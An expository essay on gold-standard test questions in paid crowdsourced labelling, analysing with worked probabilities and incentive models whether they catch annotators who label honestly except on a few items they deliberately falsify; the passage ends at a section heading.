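# Gold-standard questions and annotators who are honest on most items but not all

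## What gold questions are and which worker they may miss

Companies and researchers get much of their data from people they never meet. Someone who needs ten thousand photographs tagged can post the job on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where strangers will do it a page at a time for small sums. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, calls the person who commissions and pays for the work the *requester* and the people who do it the *workers*. The platform passes tasks and answers between them. The requester has to check the answers because workers vary in skill and motive, and the requester knows neither. But having an expert recheck every item would mean repeating the labelling, which would wipe out the saving.

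A *gold question* is an item whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in among the paid work to test the worker. Every other item in the job is an *ordinary item*, whose answer the requester doesn't know and is paying to learn. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call gold questions the most common quality check in paid crowd work. On their account, a good gold question has one objective answer and looks enough like the ordinary items that a worker won't pick it out, though whether workers can do so anyway is a separate question. Gold is also expensive, because an expert usually has to write the answer and the requester then pays workers for answers that add nothing to the dataset. The *gold pool*, the full set of gold questions available for a job, is therefore normally much smaller than the job itself.

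Workers may meet gold questions at two points. In an *entry test*, they answer a batch of gold questions before seeing any ordinary items. In a *hidden test*, unmarked gold questions are mixed in with the ordinary items during the paid work. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, and call the entry test a "qualification test". Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018) point out in *CrowdEval* that if there is only an entry test, workers have no further reason to take care once they pass it. Hidden tests are meant to give them that reason.

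### The set-up used throughout

One concrete arrangement will serve for the rest of the discussion. It is the default on Figure Eight, a labelling platform formerly named CrowdFlower, as Checco and colleagues describe it:

- A worker's first page holds 10 gold questions and nothing else.
- Every later page holds nine ordinary items and one gold question.
- To count as trusted, a worker must have answered at least four gold questions and got 70% of them right. This 70% is the *pass threshold*, the accuracy on gold below which the requester removes a worker.
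- Three different workers answer each ordinary item.
- No worker sees the same gold question twice.

Checco and colleagues apply these settings to a job of 2,000 ordinary items with a gold pool of 100, and let each worker do at most nine pages after the first. A worker who reaches that limit answers 81 ordinary items and 19 gold questions. At three answers per ordinary item, the job needs 6,000 answers, so the requester needs at least 75 workers.

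Giving one item to several workers and comparing their answers is called *redundancy*. In the simplest version, the requester takes the majority answer. Redundancy is a separate check from gold questions, though most jobs use both.

Appen, the company that took over Figure Eight, gives no pay to a worker who fails the entry page and never lets them return to that job, according to its *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*. After entry, the platform removes a worker whenever their accuracy falls below the minimum and disregards all of their answers, according to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*. It then replaces those answers with ones from workers who have stayed above the minimum, as Appen's *Quality Management* explains. A worker who just passes the entry page with seven right out of ten and misses the next gold question falls to 7 out of 11, or 64%, and is removed.

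Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, which covers one of the company's present products, still describes an entry test followed by hidden gold questions. The requester chooses the threshold and the frequency. The gold questions are also used for teaching. By default, a worker sees the right answer and the reason for it after each gold question, and can contest a question that seems unfair. If the requester then corrects or withdraws the question, the worker's score changes to match. A requester who worries that workers are sharing answers can switch the feedback off, and workers then don't learn that the item was gold.

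Recent research projects that collect judgements of language-model responses use similar proportions. In *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing among a model's possible responses, about 10% of the items raters saw were checks, a mix of gold questions and attention tests (items that anyone who is reading will get right). The researchers excluded raters who missed more than about a fifth of the gold questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large multi-country dataset of such judgements, reports that 9.4% of tasks in the training phase were attention tests and that the researchers removed anyone who failed two. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

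### Four kinds of worker

A requester looking at a column of answers may be looking at the work of any of four people.

Careful workers read each item and follow the instructions, but they still make mistakes, so a pass threshold has to allow for some. In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011) had 33 workers grade how relevant web documents were to a search query, on a five-point scale. They classed 55% of the workers as proper workers, and these matched the majority answer three times in four.

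Unskilled workers try to answer correctly but fail because they misread the instructions or find the task too hard. Vuurens and colleagues put 6% of their workers in a class like this, with an average precision of 0.45. These workers score low on gold questions because their work is bad, and their answers to ordinary items will be about as bad, so the requester can interpret the score without knowing their motives.

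Some workers click at random for the money, an old complaint that still holds. *Brexit Means Brexit*, a 2026 study of political opinion on Reddit, hired workers with approval ratings of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Several of the most prolific still labelled posts without reading them, some at random and some by a fixed rule. According to the paper, a high approval rating means little because requesters hesitate to reject bad work when workers may retaliate with bad reviews.

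Gold questions screen out random clicking rather well. When items have two possible answers, someone tossing a coin gets seven or more of the ten entry questions right about 17% of the time. If the platform removes workers as soon as their running score drops below 70%, fewer than 2% of coin-tossers will still be working after the nineteenth gold question. With four possible answers, only about one random clicker in 285 passes the entry questions. These figures are binomial calculations based on the Figure Eight settings. As Vuurens and colleagues note, someone who always presses the same button can do better if one answer is much more common than the others. A requester can make that tactic less effective by spreading the gold evenly over the possible answers.

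The *selectively reliable worker* answers honestly on most items and deliberately falsifies a chosen few. This worker is as skilled as the careful worker. The motive for falsifying relates to the content of certain labels, not to saving effort.

### What requesters have actually seen

The fullest description of misbehaviour comes from Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*. They put a 34-question survey in front of 1,000 CrowdFlower workers, with two simple test questions in it. Of these workers 568 passed both tests and 432 failed at least one. Only 335 of those who passed gave faultless responses to the rest of the survey. Five experts then read the responses of the other 665 and sorted them by behaviour. (A worker could fall into more than one class.)

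Nearly 60% of the workers who had failed a test were what the paper calls fast deceivers, who pasted the same text into every box or typed gibberish to finish quickly. About 65% of the flawed workers who had passed were rule breakers, who, for example, gave three keywords where the instructions asked for five. Smart deceivers, about 13% of the 665, kept to the required format and took some care not to fail any check, but filled the boxes with irrelevant words such as "one, two, three". A little over 6% were "gold standard preys", whose work was fine but who missed a test question through inattention. The remaining class, around 2.5%, were people who were not eligible for the survey.

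Requesters designed gold questions to catch fast deceivers and honest but unskilled workers, though a survey with no hard questions would reveal few of the latter. Both groups tend to fail test questions and real work alike, so their gold answers are a fair guide to the rest of their work. The link is weaker for other workers, because rule breakers could answer test questions correctly and smart deceivers watched for them. Of the 568 workers who passed, 233 (41%) submitted defective responses, and Gadiraju and colleagues conclude that test questions alone are not enough. Applying this result to labelling calls for some caution, because two attention checks in a survey are a much weaker test than nineteen gold questions that resemble the work. Gadiraju and colleagues also warn that nobody can determine a worker's real intentions from the responses.

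None of those five classes is the selectively reliable worker. The smart deceiver is the most similar in guile, but wants to be paid for doing little and gives bad answers throughout. Vuurens and colleagues describe a "semi-random spammer", 9% of their workers, who gives useless answers to most questions and proper answers to a few in the hope of escaping detection. This is nearly the reverse of the selectively reliable worker, whom their method could not have found because it compared each worker's votes with the majority and looked for a poor overall match. The experts in the CrowdFlower survey would have had the same trouble, since they would have classed a worker whose visible answers were nearly all good as a good worker.

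Other writers recognise this type of worker. Zheng and colleagues distinguish spammers, who answer at random to collect the money, from malicious workers, who give wrong answers on purpose. Qiu and colleagues describe workers with a hidden agenda who slant their answers, for instance to promote a certain object. In their statistical model, however, they put malicious and careless workers in one group defined by lower accuracy. This is mathematically convenient, but it leaves out workers who have an agenda and a high score.

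It is hard to say how common such people are. The nearest thing to a measurement is an experiment in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), which used one crowdsourcing task to hire workers to act against another. About a third agreed to hand over potentially sensitive information from the second task, and a higher payment doubled the number. The experiment does not show that the same people would have entered false labels, but it does suggest that an outsider with money could recruit workers.

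### The running example

Suppose the 2,000 ordinary items are customer reviews of electronic goods, and workers mark each as favourable or unfavourable. Forty of the reviews concern one company's phone, and we assume for simplicity that all forty are complaints. One worker wants the phone to look good. This worker labels every other review carefully and correctly, but marks all forty complaints as favourable.

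The forty complaints are the rater's *target items*, the items that a selectively reliable worker has chosen to falsify. The *target share* is the fraction of all items that are target items, here 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. A rater who works to the nine-page limit will see 81 ordinary items, including between one and two target items on average. If this rater makes no honest mistakes, 98% of the labels across the job's mix of items would be correct, which is above the 70% pass threshold.

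Redundancy gives some protection. Two other workers also label each complaint, and if both are correct, they outvote the rater. The false label wins only if a second worker also gets that item wrong, by accident or through collusion, or if the requester bought only one answer per item. False labels on a small share of items can still do a lot of damage, because those forty reviews are all the data a requester has on what customers think of that phone.

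There are three views on whether gold questions will catch or deter this rater. The first is that gold measures workers well enough, because it removes most of the people who do bad work, which makes the remaining labels more accurate, and the rare saboteur does little damage overall. The second is that if pay depends on gold and workers cannot tell which items are gold, they earn the most by labeling every item honestly. The third, opposing view is that gold shows only competence. A good score proves that the rater can label correctly, but not that the rater did so on the forty reviews that mattered.

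## The case that hidden gold measures workers well enough

The simplest way to learn how often a worker is right is to ask some questions with known answers and count the correct responses. Platform operators base their case for gold on this. The requester compares each answer with an expert's, so the measurement doesn't depend on other workers' answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also claims that gold lets requesters measure workers accurately.

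Without gold, a requester usually has to score workers by how often they agree with one another. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, point out that this assumes most workers are correct. Agreement works surprisingly well when that assumption holds. Earlier studies found that scores based on agreement alone were almost as good as scores computed with every true answer known. But agreement is misleading if, for example, two of the three workers who label a complaint about a phone collude to mark it favourable. The majority is then wrong and the honest worker looks unreliable, whereas gold would at least protect the honest worker's score.

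Honest workers can agree with one another and still be wrong, for example if they all guess prices 10% too high. Liu and colleagues note that a requester can't determine such biases from the workers' answers alone and needs some known answers or other outside information.

Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, simulated a crowd of 100 workers in which good workers were scarce and a tenth were adversaries who avoided the right answer whenever they knew it. Where skill and difficulty varied most, a plain vote got 23.4 items wrong on average, and weighting each vote by the worker's accuracy on gold reduced that only to 22.1. A fuller statistical model, which estimated skill and intention together, got 19.9 wrong without gold and 16.9 with it. In some of the easier settings, gold made almost no difference to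 the fuller model. Gold therefore helped, but less than the argument above might suggest.

### What nineteen gold questions can tell a requester

In the Figure Eight set-up, a worker who stays to the page limit answers 19 gold questions. Seventy percent of 19 is 13.3, so passing takes 14 correct answers. If a worker gets each gold question right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

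$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=14}^{19}\binom{19}{k}p^k(1-p)^{19-k}.$$

For someone tossing a coin on two-way questions, $p=0.5$ and all $2^{19}$ patterns of right and wrong are equally likely. The sum is

$$\frac{11628+3876+969+171+19+1}{524288}=\frac{16664}{524288}\approx 3.2\%.$$

A worker who is right 90% of the time fails only by making six or more mistakes. It is easier to add up the chances of zero to five mistakes and subtract:

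$$1-(0.13509+0.28518+0.28518+0.17956+0.07980+0.02660)\approx 0.9\%.$$

So one test at the end would pass about one in 31 workers who answer by coin toss and wrongly reject about one in 116 good workers, which is respectable for 19 questions.

The platform doesn't wait until the end, though. Its running check, from the entry page on, is a stricter rule, and it is stricter for everybody:

| Worker's true accuracy | At least 14 of 19 at the end | Never below 70% from the entry page on |
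|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| 95% | 99.98% | 99.7% |

Checking continuously nearly halves the number of coin-tossers who get through, but it raises the share of wrongly removed workers, among those who are right 90% of the time, from 0.9% to 3.8%. About nine in ten of these wrongful removals happen by the thirteenth gold question, when one more mistake still changes the score a lot. Nineteen gold questions separate good workers from coin-tossers very well, but they are rather bad at separating good workers from fairly good ones. A worker who is right 80% of the time has a 30% chance of removal, while one who is right only 60% of the time has a 10% chance of staying.

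Operators can reply that separating good workers from clickers is most of what a requester needs. Suppose half the people who turn up toss coins and the other half are right 90% of the time, and the requester takes the majority of three answers to each two-way item. With no gold, the average answer is right 70% of the time and the majority 78% of the time. Apply the running check, replace the removed workers with others who have survived it, and coin-tossers shrink to about 2% of the workforce. The majority is then right about 97% of the time. (This assumes that workers err independently, which colluding workers don't.)

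*Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers, 1,000 items with two possible answers, and ten gold questions. One rule chose workers by their gold scores and allowed for the noise in those scores. It picked fewer than ten people but still got more accurate labels than a rule that spent the whole budget on the top scorers. Every method tested did better with more gold questions.

The returns diminish, however. For numerical estimates, Liu and colleagues derive an expected squared error of

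$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a worker's random error, $r$ the number of workers per ordinary item and $k$ the number of gold questions each worker answers. The $1/k$ is the price of having to estimate each worker's bias from gold. At 19 gold questions it adds about 5% to the error. But every gold question also uses up an answer that could have gone to an ordinary item, and their formula puts the best number at about the square root of the worker's total. For someone who answers 100 items in all, it gives nine. Yes-or-no labels don't follow this model exactly, but the result suggests that 19 in 100 is already generous for the purpose of scoring workers.

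### Gold while the job runs, and gold made to order

Gold questions also let a requester find out that a worker is clicking at random without waiting for two other people to label the same reviews. Appen checks each gold answer as it comes in, so replacement work can start while the job is still open.

Workers can also learn from gold questions, and Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells requesters to write very clear reasons for the answers. If the reviews job has an awkward rule, such as not counting a complaint about delivery against the phone, a worker can learn it from one early mistake instead of repeating the mistake 80 times. The gold score is then a slightly odd measurement, because the worker's accuracy may be improving while the requester measures it, but requesters have no reason to object to that.

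Gold can also show requesters which of their questions need fixing. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions in a chosen style, ran its evaluation on CrowdFlower with the 70% threshold. The researchers labelled a small set of clear examples by hand, then revised or dropped the few that workers consistently missed. To get more gold, they added items on which all three annotators had agreed. This takes little work, and they report that CrowdFlower's documentation recommended it. But it loses some of the independence that made gold attractive, because an item on which three workers made the same mistake, or told the same lie, would become an "answer" used to grade everyone else.

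Generated gold, also called programmatic gold, avoids that problem. An expert first confirms that some items are correct. A program then copies each item and inserts one known error, which should be of a kind that workers tend to overlook. For a business listing, the program could swap in the phone number of a different business. The requester therefore knows the right response to the altered listing, and a worker who approves it has not checked the number. One verified listing can produce several such questions, each with an explanation to show workers who miss the error.

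Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed the method in *Programmatic Gold*. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, their study indicates that a requester can get high-quality data by using more gold per item of work, without paying more. They worked at CrowdFlower, which had a commercial interest in the result.

To find out whether gold has improved the labels on ordinary items, a requester can run an *audit*, in which an expert checks a random sample of those labels after workers submit them. Small audits are imprecise. If audits of 100 labels each find 80 right in a job without gold and 90 right in the same job with gold, the true improvement could plausibly be anything from roughly zero to 20 points. An audit also gives an average for the whole job, and an audit of 100 labels would be very unlikely to expose a worker who had falsified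 one or two of 81 labels.

### What gold adds when workers already check one another

Zheng and colleagues measured how much gold improves the final labels and mostly found a small benefit. They studied *truth inference*, methods that work out the right answers from several workers' conflicting ones. Most of these methods start by giving every worker equal weight and estimating each item's answer from the votes. They then score each worker against those estimates, recount the votes with more weight on the high scorers, and repeat until the results stop changing. Gold from an entry test can supply the starting scores in place of equal weights, and hidden gold can fix the answers to some items throughout, so that the method always has some known answers to score workers against.

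For the entry test, Zheng and colleagues gave each worker a score on 20 gold questions. On one dataset of sentiment judgements, the workers had really taken such a test. For the other four datasets, the researchers simulated one by drawing 20 times at random from each worker's own answers and marking them. Eight methods could use the scores. The results were mostly close to nothing:

- On the sentiment data, with the real test, accuracy changed by between −0.10 and +0.05 percentage points.
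- On a product-matching dataset, nearly every method improved, by 1.35 points at most.
- The largest gain was 7.03 points, for a method called ZenCrowd, on a dataset where the average worker was right only 53% of the time. It moved ZenCrowd from 48.2% to 55.2%, or from worse than a simple majority vote to slightly better than one.
- Another method lost 1.26 points on that same dataset.
- On numerical judgements, the test scores increased the errors of two methods and left the third unchanged.

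To test hidden gold, they revealed the true answers to a random share of the items, from none up to half, and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy generally rose as they revealed more, but only a few methods improved much, and accuracy on the sentiment data barely changed. An earlier simulation, *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (2012), also found that with crowds of 20 people, the more answers its model was given, the more of the remaining ones it inferred correctly.

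The number of answers per item explains much of the pattern. Twenty workers had answered each sentiment item, which is enough for a method to find the weak workers unaided. Only three had answered each product item, so good starting scores helped. The Figure Eight set-up also uses three, which makes the product result more relevant to an ordinary paid job.

These figures are largely compatible with the operators' case. Zheng and colleagues took answers that workers had already given and measured how much better a method could combine them if it also had some gold. The gold therefore couldn't remove workers, teach them or make them more careful, as it can on a live job. In the earlier calculation, the rise from 78% to 97% came entirely from removing coin-tossers. If gold has a large benefit, most of it probably comes from removing and teaching workers during the job, and little from knowing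 afterwards how heavily to weight their answers. A platform operator would claim roughly the same. This also means that a requester who can afford 20 answers per item, and has grounds to think most of the workers are honest, may not need gold much.

### What has to be true for this to work

The argument depends on a worker's gold answers being a fair sample of all their answers. This is true only if workers cannot tell gold items from ordinary ones and their accuracy on gold carries over to ordinary items.

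Papers in this field often assume that gold is hidden without saying so, but Kurve and colleagues state it: "We assume the crowd is unaware which tasks are probes." (A probe is a gold question.) They conclude that a malicious worker can't fool the system by adopting a special strategy for the probes. The binomial sums above depend on the same assumption. A worker who can recognise all 19 gold questions is certain to pass, whatever happens on the other 81 items, and accuracy on the real work can fall once workers have learned the gold questions.

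Even if workers could not tell gold from ordinary items, their performance on gold might not match their performance on the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends choosing gold that has certain answers and the same format and distribution as the other items. Both rules are sensible, but they conflict because real jobs contain doubtful items, and a requester who insists on certainty will leave those out of the gold pool, as *SemStyle* did by picking clear examples.

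Easy gold questions measure workers poorly for two reasons. They inflate everyone's scores, so a worker who gets 90% on gold may get 75% on the real work. They would also miss most of the difference between good and poor workers. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), a study of labelling for search engines, found that good workers did much better than poor ones on the harder tasks but hardly any better on the easy ones. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends that an entry test cover the different kinds of question in the job, which helps if the requester knows what those kinds are.

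A dishonest worker could also exploit the gap in difficulty. Kurve and colleagues define a "complex" adversary who answers the easier items correctly and falsifies the harder ones that he is able to solve, so he would do well on easy gold questions. They give equations for this worker but ran their experiments only with the simple kind, who falsifies everything he can.

The most direct recent test of carry-over had a mixed result. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, studied jobs in which workers watch an original clip and a processed copy and say which looks better. They invited back 26 workers whose earlier ratings had looked suspicious and gave them four versions of the gold questions. Fifteen passed the original version, a version with the two clips swapped, and a version with random file names, but failed the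 fourth, in which the researchers had re-encoded the worse-looking clip to make its file bigger. These workers had apparently been getting the answer from the file data instead of judging the picture.

The shortcut badly distorted ratings of the ordinary items. One was a clip compressed so lightly that, in theory, nobody should see a difference, so it should have scored about zero on a scale from −3 to +3. Workers rated it −1.6 when the job had no gold, and those who passed the original gold rated it −1.9. They didn't need to work out which items were gold, because the same shortcut gave the right answer on gold and the wrong one elsewhere.

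With gold that gave no such clue, the rating was −0.1. Naderi and Cutler used the new questions to reject 38.8% of submissions, and had planted a second set of gold to check the rest. The remaining submissions passed this second set in 97.5% of cases. This is good evidence that well-made gold can predict performance on similar items, but weaker evidence about the rest of a job, because the second set was also gold, with clear answers that the researchers had chosen.

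## The case that pay tied to gold makes honesty worthwhile

Economists judge a check by its effect on people's choices. In their view, gold questions work if a worker who considers entering a false label expects to lose more than they gain, even if some false labels go uncaught. A few gold questions could then deter false labels on thousands of ordinary items that no expert reviews.

### What a false label costs the worker

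Suppose the requester applies a *one-strike rule* and removes any worker who gets a single gold question wrong. A worker is thinking of falsifying an item. If the item is ordinary, the false label brings a gain of $b$, such as a bribe. If it is gold, the worker loses $L$, which covers any pay the requester withholds and the future earnings that go with the job. With $p$ as the chance that the item is gold, the worker's expected gain from falsifying it is

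$$b(1-p)-pL.$$

Honesty pays better whenever this is negative, that is, when

$$b(1-p)<pL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad b<\frac{pL}{1-p}.$$

With $L=\$50$ and $p=5\%$, the limit is $2.50/0.95$, or about \$2.63. A worker who cares only about money would refuse \$2 per false label and accept \$3. With $p=0$, the limit is zero however large $L$ is, so the threat does not deter false labeling.

The limit is the same for every false label, as long as the worker keeps the bribes already earned. If the requester discards all of a removed worker's answers, as Appen does, a briber may pay only for the labels that survive, and the worker then has more to lose with each false label. At \$5 a label, a worker who has given nine false labels without being caught could lose \$45 in bribes as well as the \$50. The tenth has an expected gain of \$4.75 and an expected loss of \$4.75, so it is no longer worthwhile.

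Figure Eight's default settings are much more lenient than a one-strike rule. A worker with a perfect entry page can miss any four of the nine hidden gold questions and still be above 70%, so the first false label on gold carries no penalty. But a requester can't simply switch to one strike, because honest workers make mistakes too. Someone who is right 95% of the time has only a 38% chance of answering 19 gold questions without a mistake. A harsh penalty is easier to defend if honest workers can avoid it when they are unsure.

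### "Double or Nothing"

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, let workers skip any question by adding an "I'm not sure" button. Their example has three gold questions and a reward that starts at 10 cents. The reward doubles for each gold question the worker gets right and stays the same for each one skipped, so a worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents. A single wrong answer on a gold question reduces the reward to zero.

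Under the general rule, the requester chooses a confidence threshold $T$. On gold questions, each right answer multiplies the reward by $1/T$, each skip leaves it unchanged, and each wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a question is gold and the worker believes an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, giving that answer multiplies the expected reward by $q/T$. This is above 1 only when $q$ is above $T$, so the worker expects to earn the most by answering in those cases and skipping otherwise. The worker doesn't know which questions are gold, but this strategy is best for every possible set of gold questions, so it is also best on average.

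Doubling corresponds to $T=1/2$, which wouldn't suit the phone reviews. With two possible answers, a worker's better guess always has at least an even chance of being right, so nobody would gain by skipping. Shah and Zhou use $T=0.75$ in their simulations of two-way questions. At that setting, a worker should skip when 60% sure and answer when 80% sure.

Under what they call the "no-free-lunch" condition, a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong gets the minimum payment. They prove that their rule is the only one that meets this mild-sounding condition and still makes workers answer and skip as the requester wants. They also prove that, among all rules that give workers the right reasons to answer and skip, theirs pays the least to people who guess at random. In the 80-cent example, someone who answers by coin toss expects 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds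 up a fixed reward for each right answer.

These results assume that every question has one right answer, that the gold questions are placed at random and workers can't identify them, that workers know how confident they are, and that workers want to maximise their expected payment. In *Millionaire*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) build a similar payment rule for workers who can ask for hints, and they call random gold and payment-maximising workers the standard assumptions in this kind of analysis.

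Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, with 35 workers per task for each payment scheme. Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the cost was about the same or lower. After majority voting, the error rate was lower in most cases, often by half or more. But the experiment didn't test deterrence, and because the comparison group had no skip button, it can't separate the effect of the payment from that of skipping. Shah and Zhou say that workers who see a scheme for a few minutes, with a few dollars at stake, can't be expected to understand it fully, and that they wouldn't expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much. They expect the incentives to matter when a platform adopts the rule for the long term or when more money is involved.

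The deterrence condition depends on how much a worker stands to lose. Suppose three questions in a task of 60 are gold, so that $p$ is again 5%, and a worker who knows every answer will earn 80 cents by being honest. Falsifying one item carries a 5% chance of losing the 80 cents, so the payment deters only bribes below about 4 cents. The rule makes honesty the best policy for a worker whose only income from the task is the requester's payment, but very little outside money can change that. Shah and Zhou also note that crowdsourcing platforms don't let requesters charge workers a penalty, so a requester who wants a larger loss $L$ has to offer larger rewards or work that people want to keep.

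### A worker who aims for the pass mark

*Double or Nothing* is about getting workers to report what they believe, while a second group of models is about getting them to make an effort. Economists call this second problem a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the principal, here the requester) pays another (the agent, here the worker) whose effort it can't see. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* applies this model to companies that buy labels for language models. The company pays a base wage, estimates the worker's effort from $n$ gold questions, and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The worker knows the terms and picks the level of effort that best balances pay against trouble.

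If a worker's effort were fixed at some level above the pass mark, their chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the number of gold questions, $n$, grew. But a strategic worker knows that a longer test is more accurate. Someone comfortably above the mark is almost certain of the bonus and could work a little less hard at hardly any risk, so effort falls towards the mark.

The paper's simplest case shows how far. Each gold answer gets a score that varies around the worker's effort $\theta$ with a variance of 1, and the worker receives a bonus $W$ if the average score reaches the pass mark $\tau$. The gain in expected bonus from a little more effort is

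$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}.$$

This is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and it gets taller and narrower as $n$ grows. Far above the mark it is nearly zero, so extra effort there earns nothing. The worker cuts back until the curve rises to meet the cost of a little more effort, which happens at a distance above the mark of roughly

$$\theta-\tau\approx\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}.$$

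At that distance the chance of failing is of order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, and the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome shrinks at the same rate. The theorem extends this result to a broad family of statistical tests and shows that, in general, no pass-or-fail bonus that induces the desired effort can do better.

The chance of failing falls much more slowly at the theorem's rate than at an exponential one. If a worker has a 10% chance of failing a test of 25 gold questions, a test of 100 would reduce that chance to 0.01% at a purely exponential rate, but only to about 4% at the theorem's rate. These rates describe long tests and leave out constants, so the figures are only a rough guide. The uncertainty raises the requester's costs, because workers in the model dislike risk and want more money to accept a bonus they might miss by bad luck.

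Paying in proportion to the average gold score avoids the sudden change in pay at the pass mark, and the company's loss compared with observing effort directly then shrinks faster, as $1/n$. The drawback, according to the paper, is that the company has less control over how much effort the worker chooses. With a pass mark, the company knows that a strategic worker will end up slightly above the mark.

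In the Figure Eight set-up, a worker capable of 95% accuracy could let it drop to 90%, and the risk of removal would rise only from 0.3% to 3.8%. The worker in the model accepts lower accuracy to save effort on every item, but the rater who wants the phone to look good could make the extra errors only on the phone complaints.

### When effort differs from item to item

Both papers on annotators' effort leave that possibility out. In one version of the golden-questions model, a given worker is equally likely to treat each item with care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use the same set-up and say that they don't start by assuming bad intentions. They contrast their workers, who label at random to save effort, with those in a model by Hao and Duan (2024), who misreport their preferences to sway the result in their favour. Modelling effort rather than dishonesty is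 common in this branch of economics. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a contract as performance-based pay meant to draw out effort, as distinct from payments meant to draw out truthful reports. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026), the worker also chooses effort to maximise expected pay minus the cost of that effort.

Now suppose the worker can choose one level of effort for phone complaints and another for everything else. If the gold pool contains no phone complaints, carelessness or dishonesty on them doesn't affect the chance of passing. The bell curve above describes the reward for effort on the kinds of item in the gold pool, so the reward for effort on phone complaints is zero. Doubling the bonus would make the worker more careful with the other reviews but not with phone complaints. Likewise, the $p$ in the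 deterrence condition is the chance that this particular complaint is gold, which can be zero even when one item in ten across the job is gold.

The most useful model here lets effort vary. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study workers who check labels suggested by an AI system. When the suggestions are nearly always right, a lazy worker can accept them all and still do well on ordinary gold questions. They show that if workers earn a fixed amount per correct answer, the payment needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. This minimum rises tenfold if the error rate drops from 10% to 1%. More elaborate rules based only on accuracy can slow the growth, but the cost still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

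Their remedy is to plant *sentinel tasks*, which are gold questions where the system deliberately shows the worker a wrong suggestion. A worker who corrects it earns a bonus. In their simplest example, with a risk-neutral worker, the effort spent on a type of item equals the bonus times the share of sentinels among items of that type, and does not depend on the AI's accuracy.

The guarantee covers every item because the requester mixes gold questions into every type of item at the same rate. If one type had none, the formula would give zero effort for that type. So pay tied to gold can work even when workers treat some items differently from others, provided the gold includes those types of item. But Yin and colleagues guarantee only effort. A bribed rater has already made the effort to read the complaint, and will still compare the expected loss with the bribe.

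### Paid and committed saboteurs

A *paid saboteur*, such as a stranger the phone's maker has hired, falsifies labels for money. A *committed saboteur*, such as an employee who believes in the product or a customer who hates its rival, falsifies them because they want the damage itself.

The deterrence condition fits the paid saboteur well, since $b$ and $L$ are both sums of money. The experiment by Lasecki and colleagues suggests that money sways some workers, but that the condition overstates how easily many others can be bribed, since most people refused. A worker who dislikes cheating will turn down bribes well above \$2.63.

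For a committed saboteur, $b$ is whatever the false label is worth to that person, which the requester can't know and which may exceed any penalty a labelling job can impose. $L$ may also be close to zero, because someone who took the job only to reach the phone complaints won't much mind losing it afterwards. Such a worker violates the assumption, shared by *Double or Nothing* and the effort models, that workers maximise their pay.

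Defenders of pay tied to gold can reply that it still helps to raise the price of a bribe. To outvote honest workers on all forty complaints, a briber needs two false labels on each, or 80 in total. If 5% of the phone complaints that workers see are gold and each worker has \$50 to lose, the bribes come to about \$210. A phone company might find that cheap, but the page limit means each worker sees fewer than two of the forty complaints on average, so the briber would have to recruit about fifty of the 75 workers.

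Longer employment raises the price further. If losing the job would cost a worker \$500, perhaps because it pays \$10 a week more than the next best work and would last another fifty weeks, the limit rises to about \$26 per false label and the scheme costs about \$2,100. The effect fades as the job nears its end, because a worker on the last page has no future wages to lose, and only withheld pay or the chance of being hired again still discourages false labels. Long employment also does less to discourage a committed saboteur, who earns the same wages as everyone else while waiting for the phone complaints to come up.

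## The case that gold shows competence but not good faith

The threat of losing the job is unlikely to deter a committed saboteur, who wants false labels rather than pay. The requester therefore has to identify that person, usually by using gold scores. Appen, promoting the gold questions in its labelling product, tells requesters that workers' consistency on them "will demonstrate their trustworthiness as individual contributors". But trustworthiness covers both being able to label correctly and choosing to do so, and a selectively reliable worker has the ability but does not always choose to use it.

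Researchers also infer bad faith from a low score. *Brexit Means Brexit* flagged workers as "malicious" if they scored below 0.25 on a measure that comes out low for anyone who labels at random. Workers with at least 20 annotations and a score of 0.5 or more went on an approved list, and from the twelfth batch onward only they could take the work. The flagged workers hadn't read the posts, which is closer to laziness than malice. A partisan who read everything and mislabelled only a few useful posts would very probably have made the approved list.

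### An accuracy for every item

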